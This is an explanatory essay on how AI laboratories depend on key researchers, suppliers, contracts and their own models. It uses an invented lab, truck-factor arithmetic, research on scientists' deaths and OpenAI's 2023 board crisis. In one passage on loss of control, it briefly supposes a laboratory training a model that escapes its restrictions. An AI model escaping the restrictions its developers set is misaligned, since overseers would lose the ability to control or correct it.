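# Key-person dependence, lock-in and capture in AI laboratories

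## The three terms, and what an AI laboratory depends on

An AI laboratory is a company or project that trains frontier AI models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Such a laboratory relies on particular researchers, founders and suppliers, on software that its engineers wrote years ago and, increasingly, on models it has trained itself, none of which it can replace quickly. Key-person dependence, institutional lock-in and organisational capture can all result from this reliance. They are easy to confuse because each leaves a laboratory less free to act, or less able to check itself, than its organisation chart implies. But they have different causes, so a measure that fixes one may not help with another.

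### What a laboratory consists of

A frontier laboratory has few employees relative to its finances. Anthropic had about 5,300 staff at the end of September 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi's close reading of the registration statement that a company files with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public. By the end of June the company had raised $141.1 billion. Only some of the staff train models, and the filing lists failure to retain key staff among the risks to the business, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

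Computing capacity takes the largest share of the spending. Anthropic had $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, of which $7.33 billion (about 58 per cent) went on computing and cloud capacity to train and run its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). This capacity consists of specialised chips in data centres and the power and networking they need. Anthropic relies on companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft for this capacity. Major cloud providers also sell models that compete with Anthropic's, and the chips depend on factories in Taiwan, according to NDTV Profit's summary of the filing, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

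The researchers use the chips to produce trained models. A trained model is stored as a very large file of numbers called weights, which training has adjusted until the model performs well. The file is easy to copy, but recreating it from scratch means repeating the training.

An AI laboratory also depends on software that customers never see. Training code spreads one job across thousands of chips and restarts it when some fail. Evaluation suites test what a model can do and how it behaves. Agent platforms let models use tools, run programs and pass work to one another.

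Laboratories get money from investors and customers, and may depend on only a few customers. Two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, without long-term contracts, the Los Angeles Times reported. Finally, laboratories depend on the bodies that govern them. Every company has a board and executives, laboratories often add safety committees, and some have more unusual arrangements. At Anthropic, a single share held for the founders carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, while a trust of five people with no financial stake can elect and remove most of the board, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*.

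### Three conditions in one invented laboratory

*Key-person dependence* means that losing one person or a small group would seriously damage the organisation for as long as it takes to replace them. The time needed to replace them matters as much as the damage. A brilliant researcher is valuable, but the laboratory does not depend on her in this sense if a colleague could pick up her work in a fortnight.

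*Institutional lock-in* means that earlier choices have made a supplier, system or practice so expensive or difficult to leave that the organisation stays even when it would now choose otherwise. A laboratory that renews with a supplier because nobody else offers better terms is not locked in, since it would choose that supplier anyway.

*Organisational capture* occurs when incentives or pressure repeatedly steer a body away from its purpose and towards the interests of a party it should direct or check. A single bad decision does not meet this definition. Capture does not require bribery or bad faith, since people whose pay depends on a conclusion can come to believe it sincerely.

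An invented laboratory, Calder, has all three. One engineer wrote Calder's training code, and nobody else can restart a large training run when it fails. Calder has also signed a ten-year computing contract that costs $40 million a month whether or not it uses the chips. A five-member safety committee must approve every launch. Its members own shares that gain value when a model goes on sale, and they have approved all twelve launches management proposed, including three that Calder's own testers advised against.

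Contractual lock-in is the least far-fetched kind of dependence. Anthropic agreed in April 2026 to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, according to the Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). A Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes describes most of the company's cloud agreements as non-cancellable.

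Calder could have any one of its three problems without the other two. If it had a monthly rental agreement and a committee of outsiders who owned no shares, it would still be in difficulty when the engineer resigned. If five people were trained to run the code and the committee were still made up of those outsiders, the contract would be just as binding. A laboratory with interchangeable staff and contracts it can cancel can still have a committee that never refuses.

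But one condition can also lead to the next. Suppose the engineer wrote her code for one supplier's chips because she knew them best. When Calder needed more capacity, only that supplier's chips would run the code, so it signed a ten-year contract. Dependence on a person had now led to lock-in, and Calder owed $40 million a month that only new products would bring in. Management grew impatient with committee members who asked for delays, did not reappoint them, and paid their successors in shares. Capture can also lead back to dependence on a person, if a captured committee ignores the testers' complaint that nobody has documented the training code. Calder could have prevented all this early and cheaply by assigning a second engineer to the code.

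### The withdrawal test

The withdrawal test is a rough way to measure how dependent Calder is on each of these things. The test is to estimate what Calder would lose, and for how long, if the person, supplier or model were gone tomorrow. In the simplest case, the total loss is the loss per month times the number of months needed to find a replacement.

| What disappears | Loss per month | Months to replace | Total loss |
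|---|---|---|---|
| The engineer, with no understudy | $20 million | 9 | $180 million |
| The engineer, with a trained understudy | $20 million | 2 | $40 million |
| The computing supplier | $100 million | 2 | $200 million |
| The safety committee | $0 | – | $0 |

With an understudy, the monthly loss is the same but lasts two months instead of nine. Measures against key-person dependence typically shorten the gap in this way, and seldom make the person less important.

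The supplier's row needs more care, because the withdrawal test measures dependence and can miss lock-in to something a laboratory hardly depends on. Suppose four years of the contract have passed and a rival now offers the same capacity for $30 million a month. If the supplier vanished and the contract ended, Calder would lose $200 million over two bad months, then save $10 million a month for the remaining seventy, or $700 million, leaving it $500 million better off. With the supplier in business, however, Calder owes $40 million a month for seventy-two months whatever it does. Moving to the rival would add $2.16 billion to that bill for no extra capacity, so Calder stays. Lock-in is measured by comparing the cost of leaving with the gain from having left.

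The zero in the committee's row is harder to interpret. If the committee disappeared tomorrow, every launch would go ahead as before, as one would expect if the committee were captured, but also if it were honest and had only ever seen safe products. Even a committee that never refuses may do some good, if product teams prepare more carefully because they know someone will review their work. The three approvals against the testers' advice, together with the shares, point to capture at Calder. Such evidence comes from comparing decisions with the facts available at the time and with the interests of those who made them.

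The arithmetic is crude in other ways too. Losses may shrink as a replacement learns the job, or grow as competitors pull ahead. Some losses, such as no longer knowing why an old safety test exists, have no obvious price.

### The right to decide and control of the outcome

Formal authority is the right to decide, and real authority is effective control over the outcome. The same person often holds both, but the interesting cases are those in which different people hold them.

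Suppose Calder's committee instead consisted of five honest people who own no shares. Before each launch, the head of testing gives them a four-page summary. They have neither the time nor the skill to check it, and they always follow its recommendation. The head of testing therefore has the real authority, although the committee still has the formal authority. This need not be capture, because the head of testing may be scrupulous and the decisions good, but their quality depends on one person whom nobody checks.

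A long record of agreement does not prove that authority has moved from a committee to its adviser. Committee members who rerun a few of the tests themselves, and would refuse a launch if the results were bad, keep their authority even if they agree with the adviser twelve times out of twelve. Whether authority has moved depends on what would happen if the advice were wrong.

People without formal authority can gain real authority when others depend on them. Calder's engineer has no right to set the launch calendar, but if she tells management that the next training run cannot start before spring, it will not, because nobody else understands the code well enough to contradict her. An AI system can end up in a similar position. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of November 2026, senior people and committees still made the go/no-go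 decisions at frontier laboratories. It also warns that the volume of AI output pushes human reviewers towards rubber-stamping.

### Internal deployment and AI agents

Internal deployment is a laboratory's use of its own AI systems in its own work, often before or without public release. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025), a primer from Apollo Research, defines it more narrowly, as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) uses the same narrow sense, and treats a system as in development while it is still being built and as deployed once it does useful work. The wider sense is more practical for studying dependence, because a laboratory can depend just as heavily on a model after putting it on sale.

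Much of this work now falls to AI agents, which are AI models that carry out multi-step work with tools, such as writing and running code. What an agent can do depends on its permissions. Stix and colleagues sort these loosely into access (such as reading the company's code or using its computing clusters), writing (producing the code that will train the next model) and execution (putting that code into use without waiting for a person). They also describe three depths of use, from occasional help with a query, through support for part of someone's work, to a virtual worker that takes over whole projects or the work of whole teams. The result of the withdrawal test depends heavily on the depth of use. Losing an occasional helper would inconvenience a laboratory, while losing its virtual workers would mean losing their projects, perhaps with no employee left who remembered how to run them.

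The models used inside the company may also differ from those the public gets. Kwon and Casper note that laboratories often do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and that employees can sometimes rewrite the standing instructions that govern a model's behaviour.

Stix and colleagues acknowledge that there was little evidence about actual practice when Apollo published their primer. They could point to GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before release, and to a few similar cases, but much of their account of permissions describes what companies might plausibly do. Later disclosures provide some of the missing evidence. Pistillo and colleagues, for example, cite Anthropic's report of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

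### Why outsiders have a stake

When a firm depends too heavily on one engineer, in most cases only its shareholders need to worry. The case for wider concern about AI laboratories is that a handful of organisations decide how the most powerful systems are trained, tested and released, and make many of those decisions out of public view. Kwon and Casper describe internal deployment as "upstream" of the products people can buy, because a laboratory's choices about how to use its best systems today shape which systems exist tomorrow, and when. Systems used only internally don't get the user reports, independent research and press coverage that released products attract. Kwon and Casper contrast this lack of outside scrutiny with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site, and with drug companies, which must submit trial protocols before testing begins.

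Kwon and Casper slightly overstate their contrast, as their own survey of the law shows. California already requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, though it has no way to verify them independently. Securities filings now also provide some information. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic disclosed that relying on its own models to build later ones is a risk, because a flaw could pass from one model to the next and be "difficult to detect or remediate".

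A filing of this kind describes risks to the business for investors, whose interests can differ from the public's. If Calder's head of testing resigned, launches might go faster for a while and revenue might rise. Judged by the company's finances, the withdrawal test would show a gain, but the public would have lost a check on what Calder releases. If the engineer's departure only delayed a product, by contrast, outsiders might not mind. The test therefore also has to cover who bears the loss.

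### Three neighbouring problems

Market concentration describes an industry in which a few sellers hold most of the market. One reason to expect it in AI is that training a model costs a great deal while answering one more query costs very little, so a leader can serve a large market cheaply. Stix and colleagues cite an estimate of $40 million to train GPT-4, against a few cents a query, in support of a "winner takes all" dynamic. No single laboratory had taken the whole market by late 2026; thezvi describes Anthropic losing ground to OpenAI in the third quarter and expects Anthropic to regain the lead in the fourth. Concentration is separate from the three conditions inside firms, since a monopolist could have none of them and each of a hundred competing laboratories could have an irreplaceable engineer. But a weakness in one laboratory can do more harm in a concentrated market, because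 there are fewer alternatives.

Customers can depend on an AI vendor. For example, a hospital's record system might run on a laboratory's model and stop working if the laboratory withdrew it. The withdrawal test applies there too, but the customer is the party at risk. Key-person dependence, lock-in and capture, as defined here, are conditions of the laboratory.

Loss of control concerns the AI system itself. Pistillo and colleagues use the term for cases in which people can no longer control what an AI system does or its effects, whether temporarily or permanently. Calder could have all three organisational conditions while its models did exactly what people told them to do, and a well-run laboratory with an independent committee could still train a model that escaped its restrictions. Linking the two means claiming that a laboratory which cannot do without a person, a supplier or a model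 will be slower to notice a dangerous system, or less willing to switch it off. That causal claim needs evidence.

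## Dependence on individual researchers

Key-person dependence is the most visible of the three conditions, because well-known researchers change employers often and usually in public. How much a laboratory loses when one leaves depends on how much of the researcher's knowledge remains in papers, code and colleagues' memories.

### Why knowledge stays in people

Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, which covers a run of departures in June 2026, lists what the most coveted researchers offer beyond papers and code: judgement about which ideas to pursue, experience of running enormous experiments, and the ability to recruit other scientists. Judgement matters because laboratories can't afford many attempts at full scale. Researchers try ideas on small models and then have to guess which will still help in a model a hundred times larger. Someone who has watched dozens of these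 guesses fail will probably guess better than a newcomer, but may be unable to say what rule she is following.

Engineers often write down less of what they know about training than they could. Suppose that three weeks into a training run at Calder, the invented laboratory, the model's error rate jumps. An engineer remembers a similar jump from two years ago, so she restarts from the previous day's saved copy of the model and skips a batch of corrupted data. The log will record the restart, but not the four other explanations she considered or why she dismissed them. Writing this up would delay the next run, new chips may soon make the notes obsolete, and few people enjoy documenting failed experiments. She may also realise that good notes would make her easier to replace.

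Management scholars call this kind of knowledge tacit. *Filling the Gap* (Poege, Gaessler and colleagues, 2022), a study of company inventors, notes that coworkers absorb some of it by working alongside the person who has it, but can hardly ever acquire her intuition.

*Team-Specific Capital and Innovation* (Jaravel, Petkova and Bell, 2018) uses the term "team-specific capital" for skills, experience and knowledge that are useful only within one collaboration. For example, two engineers who have fixed several failing training runs together know who should check what and how seriously to take each other's worries. If one of them resigns, the company loses her knowledge and also some of her colleague's, which was useful only when the two worked together.

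### The truck factor

Software engineers have a rough measure of this kind of dependence called the truck factor, the number of people who would have to leave a project, or be hit by a truck, before it was in serious trouble. Concern about the problem predates the measure. In 1994 a member of the mailing list for the programming language Python reported that people at a meeting had objected to using it because it depended so heavily on its creator, Guido van Rossum.

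Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, set out a way to calculate the number from a project's history of changes. They first score each developer's authorship of each file:

authorship = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 if she did not. DL is the number of changes she has made to it, and AC is the number everyone else has made. She counts as an author if her score is at least 3.293 and more than three-quarters of the highest score for that file. An author in this sense is someone who could maintain the file, so one file can have several.

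Suppose Calder's engineer, Ines, created a file and changed it ten times, and her colleague Tom changed it four times. Ines scores 5.51 and Tom 3.18, so only Ines is an author. If Tom had made twelve changes, he would score 4.49 and Ines 5.21. His score would be 86 per cent of hers, and both would be authors.

The algorithm then removes the person who is an author of the most files and counts the files left without an author. It repeats this until more than half the files have none. The truck factor is the number of people it has removed. Say Calder's training code has ten files. Ines is an author of files 1 to 5, Tom of files 5 to 8, and a third engineer, Mara, of files 8 to 10.

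| Person removed | Files with no author left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 of 10 | Continue |
| Ines | 4 of 10 | Continue |
| Tom | 7 of 10 | Stop |

The algorithm gives Calder a truck factor of 2, but the true figure is 1, because only Ines can restart a failed training run and losing her alone would stop the work. The algorithm's figure is too high because it gives the file that restarts training the same weight as a file that draws charts. The choice of files can also change the result. Avelino and colleagues calculated a truck factor of 250 for Homebrew, a tool for installing software, when they included the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers had contributed, and 2 when they left the recipes out.

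Of 133 popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, 65 per cent had a truck factor of one (45 projects) or two (42 projects). The core of the Linux operating system had the highest truck factor, at 57.

Avelino and colleagues also surveyed the developers. In 84 per cent of the projects where developers gave a clear answer, they agreed at least partly that the algorithm had identified the main developers. But developers of only 30 projects agreed at least partly that losing those people would put the project in trouble, while developers of 27 disagreed, mostly because they thought others could take over. Two projects had already lost their only main author and survived, although at one, problems went unresolved for a long time before a volunteer stepped in. The truck factor counts people but doesn't measure how long it takes to replace them, which is half of the withdrawal test.

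It also leaves out anything not recorded in the code. One developer told Avelino and colleagues that the real concern was the loss of institutional memory, which no automatic system could measure unless all of a project's communication were public. Others complained that the formula gives more weight to people who wrote a file long ago than to those who maintain it now. Avelino and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to closed-source software, which is what AI laboratories mostly write. *Knowledge Islands* (2024) offers some encouragement on this point. It presents a tool for mapping who knows which parts of a codebase, using a variant of the algorithm that also accounts for how recently each person changed a file. An earlier study found this variant more accurate on a mixture of public and private projects.

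Code written by AI may be a harder problem, because when an engineer accepts a file that a model wrote, the history shows her as its author even if she has barely read it. Cury and Avelino (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models*, simulated this on 24 popular projects. They removed part of developers' credit for lines of code in 10 to 50 per cent of their files, as if ChatGPT had written those lines. Most of their scenarios changed the estimates of expertise or the truck factor. They assumed that people learn less from code they paste in than from code they write, so the simulation shows how fragile the measure is but not how much the developers understood. A laboratory whose agents write much of its code could have a reassuring truck factor even if nobody there can explain the files.

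### Evidence from sudden deaths

A resignation is poor evidence of how much someone contributed, since people tend to leave when a project is going badly or a rival has offered them more. Economists avoid this problem by studying sudden deaths, whose timing is unrelated to how the work was going. They compare the dead person's collaborators with those of a similar person who did not die, and measure how much the two groups diverge after the death.

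*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008) found that after the deaths of 112 eminent life scientists, their co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed down. Each star had 47 co-authors on average, so the combined loss per star was equal to the output of about two to four co-authors. Output fell further among co-authors who worked on similar topics to the star. It fell no further when the star had good connections at the National Institutes of Health, the main public funder, so losing the star's ideas seems to have mattered more than losing any influence over grants. According to *Attack Resilience of the Evolving Scientific Collaboration Network*, the co-authors' networks continued to develop much like those of other scientists, which suggests that a shortage of new collaborators was not the main problem either.

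Jaravel, Petkova and Bell studied more ordinary inventors, using US tax and patent records for 1996 to 2012. They identified 4,714 who had died at 60 or younger, and matched each to a living inventor of the same age with the same number of patent applications. Eight years after a death, the surviving co-inventors had earnings 4 per cent lower, and citation-weighted patents 15 per cent lower, than they otherwise would have had. Both gaps grew gradually, partly because an invention takes years to become a patent.

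The loss was larger when the survivor and the dead inventor had worked together for longer or more recently, or shared more of their patents, and a senior partner was harder to replace than a junior one. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that pairs get better at working together with practice, so a survivor can't make up the loss just by finding one well-matched new partner. Other inventors at the same company who had never patented with the dead inventor suffered no measurable harm. Their patenting even rose slightly, perhaps because they gained promotions or resources.

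Poege and colleagues' study of 845 unexpected deaths among inventors in Germany comes closest to an employer's position. The surviving collaborators' patents fell by about 2 per cent overall. They fell by about 5 per cent for collaborators at other companies, but did not fall for those at the dead inventor's own company. The researchers suggest that an employer with a gap to fill turns to the people who know the work best, who can then ask for more resources and better conditions. They could not observe bargaining power directly, but collaborators at the inventor's own company were more likely to be promoted within a year and less likely to leave. If they are right, a company that fills a gap this way becomes more dependent on the people who fill it.

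A star scientist's death can even help a field. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) compared 3,076 narrow research areas in which 452 stars had worked before they died with 31,142 similar areas whose stars were still alive. After a star died, papers by the star's collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent. Papers by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent, which fully offset the decline within five years. The newcomers mostly came from other fields and drew on different research, and their papers were unusually likely to be heavily cited. They seem to have been reluctant to challenge a leading figure in her own area. Fewer of them entered areas where the star's close collaborators still controlled funding or journals.

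The general pattern in these studies is useful to an AI laboratory, but the percentages may not carry over. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as particle physics, where a few large teams share very expensive equipment. Training a frontier model is much more like particle physics than like the work of a biology department. A five-year wait is also acceptable for a scientific field but could ruin a company whose rivals release new models every few months. The studies measure what the survivors produced, so they leave out the dead researcher's own work, which may be most of what an employer loses.

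A researcher who resigns usually keeps working, often for a competitor. Poege and colleagues studied deaths rather than job moves partly because former collaborators keep exchanging knowledge after one of them changes employer. A move may therefore harm her former colleagues' work less than her death would, but harm the company's position more, because a rival gains what she knows.

### Departures from AI laboratories, 2024 to 2026

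Thinking Machines Lab is an example of a company whose value lay in its people. Mira Murati, previously OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it in February 2025 and brought about 20 former OpenAI employees with her, according to the trade publication Verdict. Investors put in $2 billion at a $12 billion valuation before it had a product. One co-founder, Andrew Tulloch, had gone to Meta by October 2025. In January 2026 the company lost Barret Zoph, its chief technology officer, and Luke Metz, another co-founder, who both joined OpenAI. Its only product then was a tool for adapting existing language models.

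Other start-ups have also lost founders. Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence, left for Meta in June 2025, after Meta tried and failed to buy the company. Three of the five founders of H Company, a French start-up that raised $220 million, have also left. Verdict attributes such losses largely to pay that start-ups can't match, although H Company's founders cited "operational differences".

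Large laboratories lose people too. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer announced that he was leaving Google DeepMind for OpenAI. Shazeer co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, and Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire him and part of the team at his company, Character.ai. Two days after Shazeer's announcement, John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein-structure system AlphaFold, said he was moving from Google DeepMind to Anthropic. Axios reported in the same week that Zoph, who had left Thinking Machines in January to return to OpenAI, was leaving OpenAI again. At xAI, Elon Musk's laboratory, at least half of the twelve founders had left by February 2026.

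These moves show that employers will pay a great deal for particular people, but they are weaker evidence that the laboratories can't work without those people. An employer might pay $2 billion because a researcher is irreplaceable, because having him eighteen months sooner than a substitute is worth that much in a race, or to keep him away from a competitor.

### Can only a hundred people build a frontier model?

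People in the industry sometimes say that about a hundred people in the world know how to build a state-of-the-art model. One source for the figure is Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 essay by a venture capitalist who invests in AI. He heard the figure, which was not based on a count, from one unnamed technologist, and he says the number has since grown.

The figure is also hard to reconcile with what happened at OpenAI. The essay names eight organisations that were building such models at the time, including Mistral, Databricks and Microsoft. If a hundred experts were spread evenly among them, each would have about twelve. Murati took about 20 people from OpenAI, yet OpenAI went on training frontier models. Perhaps most of the 20 were not among the hundred, or OpenAI had far more than an even share, or the true number of experts was much larger. The figure may also have been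 right but a poor measure of dependence, because the experts' colleagues learned the job quickly.

Probably very few people have led a full-scale training run from beginning to end, because there have been few such runs and each needs only a few leaders. A Brookings essay describes teams that manage clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands of chips, a scale nobody has tried before, and nobody can learn to do that on a university's computers. But the scarcity comes partly from the cost of the chips. If a laboratory let ten more engineers help lead its next run, there would soon be ten more people with the experience. The essay also concedes that company leaders control training budgets and that when employees resign in protest, others take their place.

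### Why OpenAI's record does not settle the matter

OpenAI is the strongest counterexample to the idea that laboratories depend on a few individuals. By the end of 2024, eight of the eleven people it had named as founders in 2015 had left, including Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and John Schulman, who led much of the work on training ChatGPT. Murati had also left. OpenAI still announced o3 that December, a model with record scores on several public tests of reasoning and programming, and in July 2025 one of its experimental models solved five of the six problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to thezvi, OpenAI was gaining ground on Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026.

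OpenAI did not need most of its founders to stay at the frontier. Several left years before the others who departed, when the company was small and trained quite different models. By the time of the later departures, it had many other experienced researchers and enough money to hire more. Its record suggests that a large laboratory can replace founders over several years, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if a laboratory suddenly lost the six people running its current training.

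A departure also takes time to affect a lab's public results. A model that comes out six months after its chief designer resigns is still largely her work. If her absence delayed the next model from March to July, outsiders would see only a successful launch in July, because nobody publishes when the model would have come out had she stayed.

The start-ups are equally weak evidence for the other side. Compared with OpenAI, Thinking Machines had less computing capacity, less revenue and fewer people who could take over, and any of these could explain a slow start. People may also have left because they already expected the company to struggle. Reporters write about famous people who move, and hardly ever about unknown engineers, whether their departure delayed a laboratory by four months or had no effect.

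Better evidence would come from inside the laboratories. Illness and parental leave, like the deaths that economists study, come at times that have little to do with how a project is going. A laboratory could compare how long training runs and repairs took during those absences with how long they took in similar periods when everyone was at work. It could also create an absence by giving an engineer a month off during which nobody may call her.

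### What a laboratory can do about it

Developers surveyed by Avelino and colleagues mentioned documentation most often as a remedy, with 36 mentions against 15 for an active community and 10 each for automatic tests and readable code. Thorough documentation helped one project that had lost its main author, but so did developers who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. Documents can record settings, known faults and the reasons for past decisions, but they help much less with deciding which promising ideas should get a share of the computing budget.

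Shared ownership of code preserves more knowledge than documentation does, because a second engineer who regularly runs the system learns things nobody would think to write down. It takes part of her time every month, whether or not anyone leaves. To compare this with the alternatives, Calder can keep the earlier figure of $20 million for each month without Ines and assume that Ines has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in any year.

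| Measure | Chance of leaving | Months to replace | Expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 9 | $36 million |
| Trained understudy | 20% | 2 | $8 million |
| Retention bonus | 10% | 9 | $18 million |
| Three months' notice | 20% | 6 | $24 million |

On these figures, an understudy is worth up to $28 million a year to Calder, and a bonus that halves the chance of Ines leaving is worth up to $18 million. The bonus looks even worse by comparison if she might fall ill, since money can't prevent that. Retention pay is still popular, perhaps because a company can arrange it quickly. Brookings puts packages for standout researchers at $5 million or more a year, and Axios adds that Anthropic and OpenAI can offer shares whose value may rise when the companies go public. Shazeer left Google despite the $2 billion deal that had brought him back, which suggests that pay mostly delays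 departures. Calder would do best to use the delay to train the understudy.

A notice period helps only if the departing employee spends it handing over her work. Companies that fear leaks often send her home on full pay instead, which is called garden leave. This keeps her away from the competitor for a few months but also prevents her from teaching her colleagues what they need to know. Non-compete terms, which bar someone from joining a rival for a set time, also protect a company's secrets but do not help fill the empty post. California law voids most of them, so OpenAI and Anthropic, which both have their headquarters there, largely cannot use them for staff in the state.

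A team can have skills that its members lack individually, and hiring the whole team keeps those skills intact. In *Teams and Bankruptcy*, Baghai, Silva and Ye studied American inventors whose employers had failed. Those who had depended on their teams later produced fewer and less influential patents. But past collaborators often moved to a new company together, and those who did became more productive. The best teams may have been the most likely to stay together, which could explain some of the gain.

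*Why the AI Race Hinges on Elite Talent* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Goodwin, describes large technology companies buying start-ups' teams to build up their own research, and investors rewriting their terms to guard against sudden departures. For the company that loses its team, such a deal is the worst case of key-person dependence, because an engineer and the person who could have replaced her leave on the same day. The buyer takes on a similar risk, since the team may later leave together.

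### Resilience and secrecy

Every remedy that spreads knowledge also increases the number of people who could leak it. Suppose that each person who knows Calder's full training method has a 20 per cent chance of leaving in a given year and a 2 per cent chance of passing the method to a rival or a foreign government, and that these chances are independent.

| People who know the method | Chance that all of them leave | Chance of at least one leak |
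|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 4% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.9% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 7.8% |

Teaching the method to a second person reduces the risk of losing it by 16 percentage points and adds only 2 points to the risk of a leak. A fourth person adds very little protection but almost as much risk of a leak as the second did. The best number is three people if both events would do equal harm and two if a leak would be five times as harmful, so relying on one person is a mistake in either case.

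Assuming that people leave independently understates the risk, however. Axios notes that one major departure can set off others, and Murati's 20 colleagues did not decide independently to leave OpenAI. If there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival hires everyone in the close group that knows a method, teaching it to more people in that group cannot bring the risk of losing it below 5 per cent. An understudy from another team, with different friends and a different manager, gives better protection.

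Laboratories could reduce the conflict by dividing the method into parts, with two or three people who know each part and very few who know them all. But someone has to know how the parts fit together, and the laboratory would then depend on that person as it did on Ines. A complete written guide to training a model would be invaluable after a resignation, but it would be just as useful to a thief, who could copy years of an engineer's learning in seconds. Calder could keep the guide in a restricted system that records every reader, and open the most sensitive chapters to a successor only when she needs them.

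Secrecy also reduces the number of people who can notice a mistake. A second engineer who can rerun Ines's checks might leak information, but she can also tell management whether Ines is right to call a strange result harmless.

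## When key people hold power over the organisation

An engineer whom a laboratory can't replace is a risk to its schedule. A leader whom the staff would follow out of the door is a risk of another kind, because the board that employs him may be unable to dismiss him without losing the company. The board then keeps the formal authority, and the leader has the real authority. The argument has four steps:

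1. A governing body may dismiss the leader.
2. If it did, staff, investors or business partners would follow him out.
3. The organisation could not survive losing them.
4. So the governing body cannot use its right to dismiss him.

A leader can hold this power without rare technical skill. Suppose Calder's chief executive has never written training code. If he fell ill for six months, a deputy could run the company, and the withdrawal test would show a small loss. But if the board dismissed him and 600 of Calder's 700 employees left too, very little of the company would remain for the deputy to run.

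### OpenAI, 17 to 21 November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit controlled OpenAI, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had helped to design this arrangement so that the company could build powerful AI without the usual market pressures, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. (OpenAI restructured in 2025.)

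On Friday 17 November, four of OpenAI's six directors dismissed Altman. They were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. In a public statement they accused Altman of not being "consistently candid" with them, but gave no examples. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chair of the board. He resigned the same day, and three senior researchers followed. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing capacity, heard about the decision only minutes before the public did.

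Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the directors to bring Altman back. Mira Murati, whom the directors had just made interim chief executive, was among them. On Sunday night the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch. A few hours later Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new research group at Microsoft.

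On Monday, employees published a letter threatening to join that group unless the whole board resigned and reinstated the two men. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it. They wrote that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who said he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the directors agreed to Altman's return, four days after dismissing him. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes him settling back in as most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. D'Angelo was the only one of them to keep his seat.

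The staff also had money at stake. Investors led by Thrive Capital had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman's dismissal put the sale in doubt, but it went ahead after he returned.

### Would the staff really have left?

More than nine in ten employees signed the letter, but that doesn't prove they would have followed Altman. An employee might have signed without feeling any loyalty to him if she expected her colleagues to go.

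Suppose a Calder engineer owns shares worth $2 million if most of her colleagues stay, and nothing if they leave. A rival offers her a package worth $1.5 million. Staying is then worth more to her only if she thinks the chance that most of the others will stay is more than 75 per cent. Without that offer, her best alternative might be worth $400,000, and she would stay unless the chance fell below 20 per cent. A rival that offers jobs to everyone can therefore turn a mild worry about colleagues leaving into a reason to go, and each new signature adds to that worry.

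Employees also give up much less by signing a threat to leave than by leaving. If the threat works, nobody has to go, and the shares recover. Employees later told Business Insider that few of them had wanted to work for Microsoft and that some had felt pressure to sign. The directors therefore gave way to a prediction that employees would leave, and how many would have done so is unknown.

OpenAI might have survived a mass resignation. It would still have had its model weights and code, and it could have hired again, though customers might not have waited. Sutskever later testified that the directors had also discussed a merger in which Anthropic's leaders would have taken over OpenAI, and that the talks ended because of practical obstacles raised by Anthropic.

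The directors' duty was to the non-profit's mission, which might not have required the company to survive. According to press accounts, Toner told executives that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. This would have been a strong reply if closing OpenAI would have stopped the work. But Nadella told an interviewer that week that Microsoft had the people, computing capacity, data and legal rights to continue alone. A mass exit would probably have moved the research to Microsoft, where the directors would have had no say.

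The directors did win some concessions. Altman and Brockman returned without their board seats, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct. He rejoined the board in March 2024, after the investigation had ended. The conclusion that a board "cannot" dismiss such a leader is therefore a little too strong. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman, but they were unwilling to accept all the consequences, so they let him return in exchange for these concessions.

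### Did the board simply handle it badly?

A rival explanation is that the directors failed because they prepared badly and explained themselves poorly. They had no successor whom the staff would accept, they had not won Microsoft's support beforehand, and they had little to say when employees asked what Altman had done.

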